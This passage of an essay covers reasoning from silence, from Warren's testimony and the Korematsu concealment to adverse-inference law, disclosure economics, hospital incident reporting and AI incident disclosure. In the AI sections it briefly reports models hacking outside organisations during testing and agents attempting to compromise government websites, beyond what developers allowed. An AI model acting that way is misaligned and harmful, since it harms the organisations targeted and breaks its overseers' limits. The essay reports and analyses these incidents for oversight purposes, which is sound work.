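People with better information were much less worried. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer in southern California, estimated that about 3,500 ethnic Japanese in the United States, or 3%, might act as saboteurs or spies, and thought the authorities could identify them individually. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, thought nobody had made the security case for mass removal. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored radio traffic, had no active cases of enemy aliens with transmitters. Its staff found that the army and navy had been reporting each other's broadcasts as Japanese. DeWitt nevertheless told Stimson on 3 February that spies on shore were in regular contact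 with submarines.

The plot never appeared. Removal could explain this on the West Coast, but not in Hawaii, where the authorities interned only a small fraction of a much larger Japanese population and no sabotage followed. The commission found that most of the few people convicted on the mainland as illegal agents of Japan were not ethnically Japanese. Warren later became governor of California and then chief justice of the United States, and he wrote in his memoirs that he deeply regretted his testimony.

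### Conservation of expected evidence

Warren's testimony became a standard example of bad reasoning through *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an August 2007 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. Yudkowsky took the quotation from a textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and repeated its mistake of calling Warren the governor, an office Warren did not yet hold. He objects that although a fifth column might well delay its sabotage, an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no fifth column. The absence of sabotage is therefore evidence against a fifth column.

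A companion post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general rule. Let H be the hypothesis that there is a plot and E the observation of sabotage. Then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

The prior probability of a plot is a weighted average of its probability given sabotage and its probability given no sabotage. If one of these is above the prior, the other must be below it. So anyone who says that the absence of sabotage makes a plot more likely has to accept that sabotage would make it less likely.

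Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probability of a plot is 10%, and that the chance of visible sabotage by a given date is 50% if there is a plot and 1% if there isn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 contain a plot, and visible sabotage occurs in 50 of those. The other 900 contain no plot, but lone individuals commit visible sabotage in 9 of them.

| | Plot | No plot | Total | Probability of a plot |
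|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 50 | 9 | 59 | 85% |
| No sabotage | 50 | 891 | 941 | 5% |

Sabotage would raise the probability of a plot from 10% to about 85%, and its absence lowers it to about 5%. The rise is much bigger than the fall but much less likely, since sabotage appears in only 59 cases out of 1,000. Weighted by how often they happen, the two changes cancel exactly, so before looking, a reader cannot expect the evidence to raise or lower the probability on average.

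Yudkowsky compares Warren's argument with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. The fault in this reasoning is hard to spot in a single trial, where the court hears only one of the two arguments. Spee saw it because he was confessor to many of the condemned. Yudkowsky notes that scientists guard against the same fault by writing down their predictions before an experiment. Readers of incident records can likewise write down what each possible finding would show before they look at a developer's record. Someone who would take a published incident as a sign of worse ones, and an empty record as a sign of a cover-up, has decided against the developer before seeing the record.

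### Plotters who wait

The absence of sabotage is not evidence for a plot even if, as a defender of Warren might argue, competent plotters would lie low until the right moment. That argument shows only that the absence need not be evidence against one. Suppose the chance of visible sabotage before the appointed day is 1% with or without a plot. Then seeing none leaves the probability of a plot unchanged at 10%.

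Quiet could raise the probability of a plot only if a plot made sabotage less likely. With these numbers, sabotage is already so unlikely without a plot that a plot could barely make it less likely. Even if the plotters kept such tight control that lone saboteurs also held back, quiet would raise the probability of a plot only from 10% to 10.1%.

DeWitt's January remark suggests a better version of the argument, similar to one that several readers of Yudkowsky's post proposed. It has three possibilities: an organised plot that waits, disgruntled individuals who don't, and no saboteurs. An absence of sabotage makes disgruntled individuals much less likely, so the combined probability of the other two must rise. An organised plot can therefore become more likely. Yudkowsky's two-way analysis is a little unfair to Warren, because Warren was predicting a coordinated attack, not just any sabotage.

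How much the absence of sabotage raises the probability of a plot depends on how confidently one expected the disgruntled individuals to act. Suppose the priors are 10% for an organised plot, 80% for disgruntled individuals and 10% for no saboteurs, and that the individuals had a 90% chance of producing visible sabotage by now. Quiet then raises the probability of an organised plot from 10% to about 36%. But it raises the probability of no saboteurs by the same amount, so the quiet is no evidence for a disciplined conspiracy over a loyal population. Even this increase depends on having been nearly sure that scattered sabotage was coming, which the intelligence services did not expect. With more modest priors of 5% each for the plot and the individuals, and an even chance that the individuals would have acted, the probability of a plot rises only from 5% to 5.1%, while the total probability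 of saboteurs of either sort falls from 10% to under 8%.

Anyone who uses the three-way version must also count scattered sabotage as evidence against the organised plot. There is little sign that DeWitt's command would have done so. The army was alarmed by apparent sabotage as well as by the lack of it. Hoover complained that it had lost its head over power lines "sabotaged" by cattle scratching their backs on the wires, and over "arrows of fire" near Seattle that turned out to be a farmer burning brush.

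If a fifth column was waiting for a Japanese attack, the time to act in Hawaii was 7 December 1941, but no sabotage occurred. Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman who gathered intelligence for Roosevelt, made this point at the time: "An attack is the proof of the pudding." The evidence from Hawaii only partly applies to California, but it is far better than ten quiet weeks on the mainland, because the attack gave even patient plotters a reason to act.

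### What the government withheld

Fred Korematsu, an American citizen born in Oakland, refused to leave his home area, and a federal court convicted him in September 1942. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in December 1944, accepting the government's argument that the removal was a military necessity. The government's lawyers had withheld much of what the government knew from the justices.

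The government's lawyers did not tell the Court about Ringle's assessment. In 1943, while they were preparing for the related case of Gordon Hirabayashi, the Justice Department lawyer Edward Ennis warned the solicitor general, Charles Fahy, that withholding it "might approximate the suppression of evidence", but Fahy did not disclose it. *Harper's Magazine* had published a version of Ringle's views in October 1942, but anonymously, so the justices could have read the argument without learning that it came from the navy's own expert.

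DeWitt's official report, which the War Department released in January 1944, repeated the story of radio transmissions from shore to submarines, although the FCC and the FBI had both rejected it. Ennis, in *Office Memorandum*, told a colleague that the report contained "numerous false statements" and that the government should not cite it to justify the removal. *Memo regarding DeWitt's Final Report* (1944) pressed for a public correction because briefs in Korematsu's case were already citing the report. In April, Attorney General Francis Biddle sent the refutation to the secretary of the interior (*Memo from Francis Biddle to Harold Ickes on DeWitt's Final Report*, 1944). Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to warn the Supreme Court, but the War Department objected. The two sides settled on a footnote without the specifics, which the Densho Encyclopedia's *Final Report, Japanese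 Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942 (book)* calls watered-down.

The report was a revision of the one DeWitt first submitted. In the original, printed in April 1943, he wrote that nobody could separate the loyal from the disloyal, and that lack of time had nothing to do with it. This was awkward for the government, whose lawyers were telling the Supreme Court that there had been no time for individual hearings. War Department officials had the passage rewritten and recalled the printed copies, and an army clerk certified that he had watched the drafts and proofs burn.

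In the early 1980s Peter Irons, a legal scholar, found the internal protests in the archives while researching a book on the wartime cases. Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the commission, found records showing that officials had set out to destroy an earlier version of the report but had never recovered the tenth copy. In the autumn of 1982, while waiting to see an archivist at the National Archives, she noticed the missing copy on a desk, in a different binding from the copies she knew.

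Korematsu's lawyers went back to court in 1983 with these documents. Judge Marilyn Patel vacated his conviction (*Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction*, 1984). She concluded that the government had knowingly withheld information while the courts were considering military necessity, and that the Supreme Court had been given "a selective record". Her ruling did not overturn the legal principle the Supreme Court had laid down in 1944 (Immigration History, a teaching site). In Hirabayashi's case, a federal court in Seattle found in 1986 that withholding DeWitt's original explanation had been a fundamental error.

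In 2011 the Justice Department admitted part of this. Katyal, then acting solicitor general, wrote in *Confession of Error* that Fahy had not told the Court about Ringle's report or about the FBI and the FCC having discredited the radio story. The Los Angeles Times' *The truth about WWII internment* (2011) noted that this wasn't really news, since commissions and courts had established the withholding long before. The admission adds little to the evidence in the documents, except that Fahy's own office no longer disputed them.

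This was concealment in the full sense, because the officials had the information, colleagues had warned them in writing that it mattered, the Supreme Court was entitled to it, and they left it out. The justices could not have learned this from the government's briefs. A suspicious justice might have noticed that the briefs did not quote the FBI, but the government would have filed much the same brief if it had simply had no helpful FBI report. Justice Robert Jackson came closest. In his dissent he noted the "sharp controversy" over the credibility of DeWitt's report and complained that no court had taken evidence on military necessity, but he did not claim to know what such evidence would show.

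Irons and Herzig-Yoshinaga's case for concealment would have been weaker if the FCC's files had confirmed the radio signals, or if the tenth copy had matched the published report. Warren and DeWitt's reasoning allowed for no such contrary evidence, because they took even the absence of sabotage as a sign of a plot. Irons and Herzig-Yoshinaga also did not have to infer from the missing drafts that the army had destroyed them, because the army had kept the certificate of their destruction.

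## Courts and markets that hold silence against the silent

Korematsu's lawyers had to find the withheld documents before a court would act on them. In other lawsuits, judges have held a gap in the evidence against the party responsible for it without learning what was missing. Economists have argued that customers and investors should treat a silent company in much the same way. The judges and economists have better grounds for their inference than Warren and DeWitt had, because the silent party has the evidence and could easily show it.

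### The chimney sweeper's jewel

In 1722 the Court of King's Bench in London heard a claim by a chimney sweeper's boy who had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. According to the report of *Armory v Delamirie*, the goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh the jewel, took out the stones, and told his master that it came to three halfpence. When the boy refused the money and asked for the jewel back, the apprentice gave him the empty socket.

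The boy won, but the jury had to value a jewel it could not see. Members of the trade testified to the price of the best jewel that would fit the socket. Chief Justice Pratt told the jurors that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best, which they did.

Pratt had good reasons for this direction. Nobody doubted that the jewel existed, the socket limited its size, the shop had taken the stones, and the goldsmith would have saved money by producing a poor one. But the direction went further than the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in 100 stones of that size are of the finest quality, and that a goldsmith with one of these would never produce it, while a goldsmith with a lesser stone would produce it four times in five. (The rest of the time, he might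 have sold it or not want to bring stolen goods into court.) Then 28 goldsmiths in 100 produce nothing, and only 10 of those 28 had the finest stone. The failure to produce it raises the probability of the finest quality from 10% to 36%, a big increase, but a lesser stone is still more likely.

The harsher presumption makes sense as a way of setting damages. If juries awarded the price of an average stone, a goldsmith who had taken a fine one would profit by keeping it out of court. A regulator who wants AI developers to report incidents might adopt such a presumption for the same reason. The 36% figure is the better guide for a reader who only wants to know what happened.

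### Adverse inference today

Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*, a court's conclusion that evidence a party destroyed or failed to produce would have hurt that party. American courts draw it in civil trials but not against criminal defendants, because the Fifth Amendment protects them from incriminating themselves. Since 1994, English law has allowed juries to hold it against defendants if they rely at trial on something they failed to mention to the police.

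Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in American federal courts. It applies when a party loses information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may do only what is needed to repair the harm. The judge must find an "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation" before presuming that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, or ending the case against that party.

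Before the present rule took effect in December 2015, courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through negligence was enough for an adverse inference. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, lists four federal appeals courts that had accepted negligence as enough, and a fifth that had done so in at least one circumstance. The new rule made negligence insufficient for electronic information but did not change the law on physical evidence, so some courts may still treat a lost notebook more harshly than a lost email. Allman (2024) describes the standard for electronic evidence as "specific intent".

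The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that intent matters because a finding of intent can itself support the inference that the lost information was unfavourable, in a passage quoted by the law firm Skadden (2018). That seems right. Somebody who destroys files to keep them from an opponent probably knows what is in them, whereas somebody careless loses helpful and harmful files alike, so a jury can't infer anything about their contents from the loss.

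Under Rule 37(e), a judge must find intent before inferring what the evidence contained. The rule therefore does not support inferring from a developer's silence that it intended to hide something.

### The unravelling argument

Courts can punish a party that fails to preserve evidence. Two economists concluded that nearly everyone in a market would disclose information even if disclosure were voluntary.

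Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may say nothing. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, so they can take silence to mean that the box is empty. If it held even three, the seller would have gained by announcing "at least three". For the same reason, buyers can take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

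The argument works for incidents too. Suppose that four equally common types of firm have had 0, 1, 2 and 3 incidents, and that every firm wants readers to think it has had as few as possible. If all of them are silent, readers assume the average, which is 1.5. Firms with 0 or 1 incidents are better than that, so they disclose. Only firms with 2 or 3 are still silent, so readers now assume 2.5. That makes a firm with 2 look worse than it is, so it discloses as well. Only firms with 3 stay silent, and readers can infer that any silent firm has had 3. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Each firm can work through the steps in advance, so firms with 0, 1 or 2 incidents can all disclose on the first day.

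Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product, which he can withhold but not misreport. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the buyer uses "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything.

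Silence can therefore raise the probability of an incident, which it could not do when developers without incidents were always silent. In the example, developers without incidents always speak, while one in three developers with incidents stays silent, so silence raises the probability of at least one incident from 75% to 100%. It is odd to call this concealment, though, because everybody can work out the counts that the worst developers withhold.

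Unravelling depends on four assumptions:

1. The firm knows how many incidents it has had.
2. Readers know that it knows.
3. Disclosure is cheap, and readers can verify it.
4. Readers are sceptical enough to assume the worst of a silent firm.

Grossman and Milgrom both acknowledge how much they assume. In Grossman's model, sellers make statements that anyone can check afterwards at no cost, such as the number of oranges in a box. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world would not qualify. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", so the buyer can detect concealment.

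Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a company blog with a handful of reassuring case studies can sensibly assume the same about the cases it leaves out.

The unravelling stops early if disclosure itself does a firm modest harm. Suppose publishing any count damages a firm's reputation as much as 0.6 of an incident would. Firms with 0 or 1 incidents still disclose, but a firm with 2 stays silent because it would gain only 0.5 by separating itself from the firms with 3. If publishing did as much damage as two incidents, no firm would disclose, because even a firm with no incidents would lose more than it gained.

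### Firms with nothing to report

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast at all, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same to them as one with no forecast.

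Suppose there are eight firms, two each with 0, 1, 2 and 3 incidents, and only one firm in each pair has counted its incidents. The four that have not counted must stay silent, and they have 6 incidents between them. If the firms that know they have 2 and 3 also stay silent, the silent group has six firms and 11 incidents, an average of 1.83. A firm that knows it has 2 therefore looks better if it stays silent. A firm that knows it has 1 is better off disclosing.

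The table gives the outcome for different shares of firms that have not counted.

| Firms that have not counted | Counts that informed firms withhold | Average incidents at a silent firm | Silent firms that are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 2.54 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 2 and 3 | 1.83 | 33% |
| 9 in 10 | 2 and 3 | 1.55 | 5% |

A silent firm is probably withholding bad news if nearly every firm knows its incident count. If few firms know theirs, most silent firms have no count to withhold, so the estimate of a silent firm's count stays close to 1.5. A firm that knows it had 2 incidents can then hide this by staying silent, because outsiders can't distinguish it from firms that never counted.

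Later events can expose a firm that kept quiet. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extended Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things are better than investors feared, they probably had it all along. Suppose the press establishes that a silent firm had at least 2 incidents. Readers now expect 2.5, so a firm with exactly 2 gains by saying so. A precise answer within hours suggests that the firm had already counted, but an answer three months later is much weaker evidence, because the firm may have started counting when the story broke.

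### How sceptical people are

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the guess, whatever the number was.

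If both players reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assume, receivers would guess 1 when a sender stayed silent, and senders would reveal every number from 2 upwards. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling was only partial.

Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected the others to do. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers, however, were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Suppose senders hide every 1 and every 2, so that the best guess after a silence is 1.5. If receivers trust senders too much and guess 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent.

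Something similar to what happens in the laboratory game can happen in stock markets. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of managers' earnings forecasts, uses a model in which share prices do not fully reflect what a missing forecast implies. In the model, investors take silence as better news than it is, so managers feel less pressure to speak and fewer of them issue forecasts.

The experiment is persuasive because the game met all the other conditions for unravelling: the sender knew the number, the receiver knew that, and revealing it was easy and reliable. Silence should have been about as damning as it can be, yet many receivers still gave the sender too much credit, which is the opposite of the furtive fallacy. The result also suggests a remedy, since receivers lacked experience of learning what was behind earlier silences. Readers of AI incident records get little of that experience,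 because they usually find out late, or never, what was behind a missing report.

### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

AI developers often do not know how many incidents they have had. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. It discovered this only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that break the limits their developers set, notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and the company says reviewing its logs will take months. Before such a review, a developer is like Dye's uninformed firms, and readers can infer little from its silence.

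Unlike the firms in the example, which either have counted or have not, a developer decides how hard to look for incidents, so it has some choice about whether to stay ignorant of them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. Readily accepting ignorance as an excuse gives developers more reason not to look, but refusing to accept it will often be unfair. Courts avoid part of this problem by imposing a duty to preserve evidence, and a duty to search for incidents would do something similar.

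Outsiders also struggle to find out what a developer knows, and ordinary readers struggle more than regulators do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently determine which systems a developer uses internally, how it uses them, or what they can do.

Reporting can hurt a laboratory's competitive position as well as embarrass it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but it also gives a competitor evidence that the laboratory has made progress, and the competitor may respond by investing sooner. More advanced laboratories lose more when this happens, so in the model they withhold reports more often. Silence might then suggest a lead over rivals as well as an alarming discovery.

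This is theory, and it concerns warnings about capabilities. A report that somebody left a password in a public file, by contrast, would give a competitor no useful information. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the competitor's response to each warning. Reporting would then do developers less competitive harm, but readers of the public record would have more silences to interpret.

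### A checked statement of no incidents

In the unravelling argument, the firm with no incidents gains the most from disclosing its record, and other firms' silence looks worse once it does. But a clean record is harder for an AI developer to prove than the number of apples in a box is for a seller. Anyone can open the box and count the apples, but a developer that announces "no incidents" shows at most that it has not noticed any.

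A *checked statement of no incidents* would have to say what kind of incident the developer looked for, in which systems, over what period, and how it searched. The developer would also have to let someone outside the company test the search. For example, an auditor could plant a few imitation incidents in the logs and see how many the developer finds.

If developers with clean records issued such statements, the lack of one could be strong evidence of an unpublished incident. In the invented example, 40 of 100 developer-quarters contain an incident, and developers publish 6 of them. If developers search in four quarters out of five, never miss an incident when they search, and always issue a statement when they find nothing, then 48 of the 60 clean quarters have statements and 12 do not. None of the 34 quarters with an unpublished incident has a statement. That leaves 46 quarters with neither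 a statement nor a published incident, and 34 of them (74%) contain an incident, compared with 36% when nobody issued statements.

Real searches miss some incidents. If searches missed one incident in four, developers would issue statements for 8 quarters that contained an incident, as well as for the 48 clean ones. One statement in seven would be wrong, even though every developer was honest. A quarter with neither a statement nor a published incident would still contain an incident 68% of the time.

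Independent evidence would make it riskier to issue a false statement. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, said it had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says the announcement came with reports that models had tried, sometimes successfully, to compromise other organisations' systems. In September OpenAI said that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that on the same day the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack another US government website. Outside researchers can often trace an attack on somebody else's website, but they need access to a developer's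 logs to check for failures that stay inside its own network.

Grossman suggests a different solution for things that buyers cannot easily verify. A manufacturer can't easily describe how well it has built a car, but buyers can easily see whether the car breaks down, so the seller of a good car can offer a warranty. Buyers will then suspect any seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay a large sum if an undisclosed incident from a given quarter later came to light. The promise would be credible only if such incidents usually come to light, since otherwise a developer with something to hide could make it with little risk of having to pay.

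A missing statement means little when even developers with clean records do not issue them. It matters more when comparable developers have searched for incidents and published what they found, which is one reason to look closely at Google's silence in 2026. Even then, the silence is better evidence of an incident than of concealment, because the developer may not have searched and so may have no results to hide.

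## Hospital reports and company filings checked against known incidents

A developer's silence is hard to interpret partly because outsiders do not know how many incidents developers fail to notice or record. Hospitals have the same problem, and US federal investigators have measured it. They used medical records to count cases where care had harmed patients in a sample, then checked how many had reached the hospitals' incident reporting systems. Two researchers have since done something comparable for AI, checking whether publicised incidents appeared in the securities filings of the companies involved.

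### Harm in the medical records

Investigators at HHS OIG, the office of the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, took a random sample of 780 patients from about a million people on Medicare who had left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for the over-65s. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians reviewed the 420 cases that the screening picked out. The physicians found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. The harm was serious in 128 of them, for instance because it prolonged the stay or led to death. About 27% of the patients suffered at least one event.

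The office then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 of the 302 events. All the hospitals had such a system, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), but the systems had captured only 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. Staff reported 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, or 11%. The unreported events included four fatal cases of bleeding caused by blood-thinning drugs.

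The true share of events reported may be somewhat higher than 14%, because the events were two years old and some hospitals may have lost the reports or withheld them for fear of liability. But if the share is close to 14%, a hospital can learn very little from the lack of a report. If each harmed patient had suffered one event, finding no report would lower the probability that a given patient was harmed from 27% to about 24%.

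A missing report means much more for some kinds of harm than for others. Staff reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a single moment and hospitals often train staff to report it, while an infection develops over days and can look like part of the illness. Administrators worried that this uneven reporting draws resources towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots. AI developers probably also record break-ins with a date and a victim more reliably than, say, a model that has given slightly worse advice for months.

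A September 2025 report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and hospitalization. Staff are unlikely to have overlooked many of these falls, so most of the reporting failures probably happened after staff knew about the fall.

### Why staff did not report

For each event missing from the 2008 records, the office asked the hospital for an explanation. The percentages below are shares of all 293 events.

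| Explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not see the event as reportable | 62% |
| – no perceptible error caused it | 12% |
| – it was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| – it did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| – it was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| – it happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| – symptoms appeared after discharge | 5% |
| – the patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
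| – no reason given | 2% |
| Staff usually report this type of event but did not this time | 25% |

Most of the 62% fall between incidents that went unnoticed and incidents judged not reportable. For example, a nurse may notice bleeding but not think of it as an incident because it is a known side effect. The same could happen at an AI developer if engineers are so used to models getting around restrictions in tests that they no longer think it worth recording.

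The 25% are more worrying, because staff had often had specific training in reporting such events. Administrators suspected that staff either were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported all of these events, the share of events captured would have risen from 14% to 38%.

None of the explanations in the table is that somebody hid the event. That doesn't show that nobody did, because the explanations came from administrators rather than the people who had failed to report, and an administrator has little reason to admit a cover-up to a federal inspector. Staff also stay quiet out of fear of punishment, which *Organisational reporting and learning systems*, an article on the English health service, calls a fundamental barrier to reporting. Some of the omissions were therefore probably deliberate, but the study gives no way to count them. If a nurse kept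 an event from the hospital, the hospital didn't know about it and so didn't conceal it.

### The 2025 follow-up

The office repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025. Physicians found 299 harm events, and hospitals responded about 266 of them. The hospitals had captured 94 of those 266 (35%) and missed 49%, and the office could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this gap to narrow definitions of harm.

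The office says the fall from 86% missed to 49% suggests an improvement, but some of the difference probably comes from the newer study's broader scope. The earlier study covered only incident reporting systems, while the newer one also counted events that hospitals had caught by other means, such as reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time.

In both studies, hospitals attributed most of the missed events to what staff thought counted as harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* breaks down the missed events in the later study: staff did not consider 46% to be harm, could not distinguish 20% from the patient's underlying disease, and said that capturing another 16% was not standard practice. Hospitals conceded that their systems should have caught 8%. In the earlier study, events that staff usually report made up about 29% of those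 missed, though the two categories are not identical.

A hospital can conceal only events it knows about, so the 94 captured events are the best place to look for concealment. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals had reported 5 of the 15 that federal programmes or state rules required them to report to an outside body. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. The office asked hospitals why they had not reported the events. Some had wrongly believed that an event did not meet the criteria, and others could not establish whether they had reported it. In one case, staff thought a patient had arrived with a bowel infection, but the reviewers judged that it had developed more than three days after admission.

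That mistake suited the hospital, but it may have been honest, and the survey can't tell us which. The office also counted "don't know" as not reported, and 15 events are too few for a reliable percentage. In the earlier 2008 sample, hospitals had reported to states only 3 of the 35 events that state rules covered. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* attributed this mainly to hospitals failing to identify the events, because their own systems had missed most of them too. Despite their limits, the newer figures suggest that hospitals often fail to report even events they have identified.

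If hospitals notice reportable events as often as they notice other harm, they noticed between 35% and 51% of them and reported about a third of those, so between 12 and 17 in every 100 would have reached an authority. The invented figures used earlier assumed that AI developers notice half of incidents and publish 30% of those, which is 15 in every 100. Hospitals differ from AI developers, but the similar results suggest that the invented figures were not too pessimistic.

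### Why a high count can be a good sign

Acute hospitals in England sent 66,931 reports to the national system for patient safety incidents between 2003 and 2005, and about 1.1 million in 2013 (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*). The number rose because more hospitals were using the system and staff were reporting more of what they saw, not because hospitals had become that much more dangerous. Over the whole decade, 70% of the reports described incidents that had done the patient no harm.

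If staff report only one event in seven, a hospital could double its count without changing its care by persuading them to report two in seven. Safety specialists therefore often read a high count as a sign of good reporting. A low count may mean that care is safe, or that staff are afraid to report harm or do not recognise it.

Howell and colleagues tested this by comparing hospitals' reporting rates with staff surveys and patient outcomes. Rates were higher where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said it punished those involved (−0.18). Both correlations are weak and leave most of the variation between hospitals unexplained. Reporting rates had no relation to death rates (−0.01). Howell and colleagues also conclude that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but their figures for overall reporting show no significant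 link. The study is stronger evidence that a high count is not a bad sign than that it is a good one. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

Ranking AI developers by their published incidents requires the same caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer has 30 incidents in a year and publishes 10% of them, while another has 10 and publishes 60%. The first publishes 3 and the second 6, so the developer with a third of the incidents looks twice as bad. Differences in monitoring can easily produce gaps this large. A developer that monitors every test run will find about five times as many incidents as one that monitors a fifth of its runs, if incidents are equally common at both.

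The kinds of incidents a developer publishes are more useful evidence than the number. A developer that reports near misses and minor embarrassments has shown that its threshold for reporting is low, which makes a lack of serious incident reports more reassuring. The same lack is little evidence that no serious incidents occurred if the developer publishes only what journalists have already discovered.

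### AI incidents in securities filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can also be checked against known incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems. Where possible, they traced the companies that the database named as developing or deploying each system to a US-listed company or parent. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, including 238 at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. They excluded another 243 incidents because the companies were private, which probably removed most of those involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

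For each incident, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following twelve months. They looked for the event itself, the technology and the type of harm, and read the sections on risks and legal proceedings in the next annual report even when the search found nothing. They sorted the incidents by the most specific disclosure they found:

- 4 incidents (1.3%) that a filing specifically identified
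- 3 for which a filing mentioned only a related lawsuit or investigation
- 278 for which the company discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms
- 22 for which they found nothing related

The search seems sound. A reading of all the relevant filings for 40 of the 300 incidents in the last two groups found no disclosure that the search had missed. Excluding the five companies with the most incidents still left 92.5% without a substantive disclosure. The three lawsuit cases are less certain, because a second coder classified all three differently.

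Nearly all of these omissions are compatible with the law, because companies generally have to disclose only what is *material*, meaning substantially likely to be considered important by a reasonable investor. For an event that may or may not happen, materiality depends on both its probability and its size. Zillow's house-buying algorithm easily met this standard, because the company took charges of about $304 million to close the business that relied on it. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. But a chatbot's bad answer can do one person terrible harm without affecting Alphabet's profits. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI, and none of the 70 involving misinformation or harmful content, led to a substantive disclosure.

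Companies disclosed the substance of 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones. With so few disclosures, the study could have detected only a very large difference, so it is unknown whether companies are more likely to disclose severe incidents.

### Generic warnings

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, often in general terms. Chincholikar and Chawla found that these general warnings were usually only loosely related to the actual incidents. Of the 278 incidents with a generic warning, the warning matched both the technology and the harm in 84, and only one of the two in the other 194.

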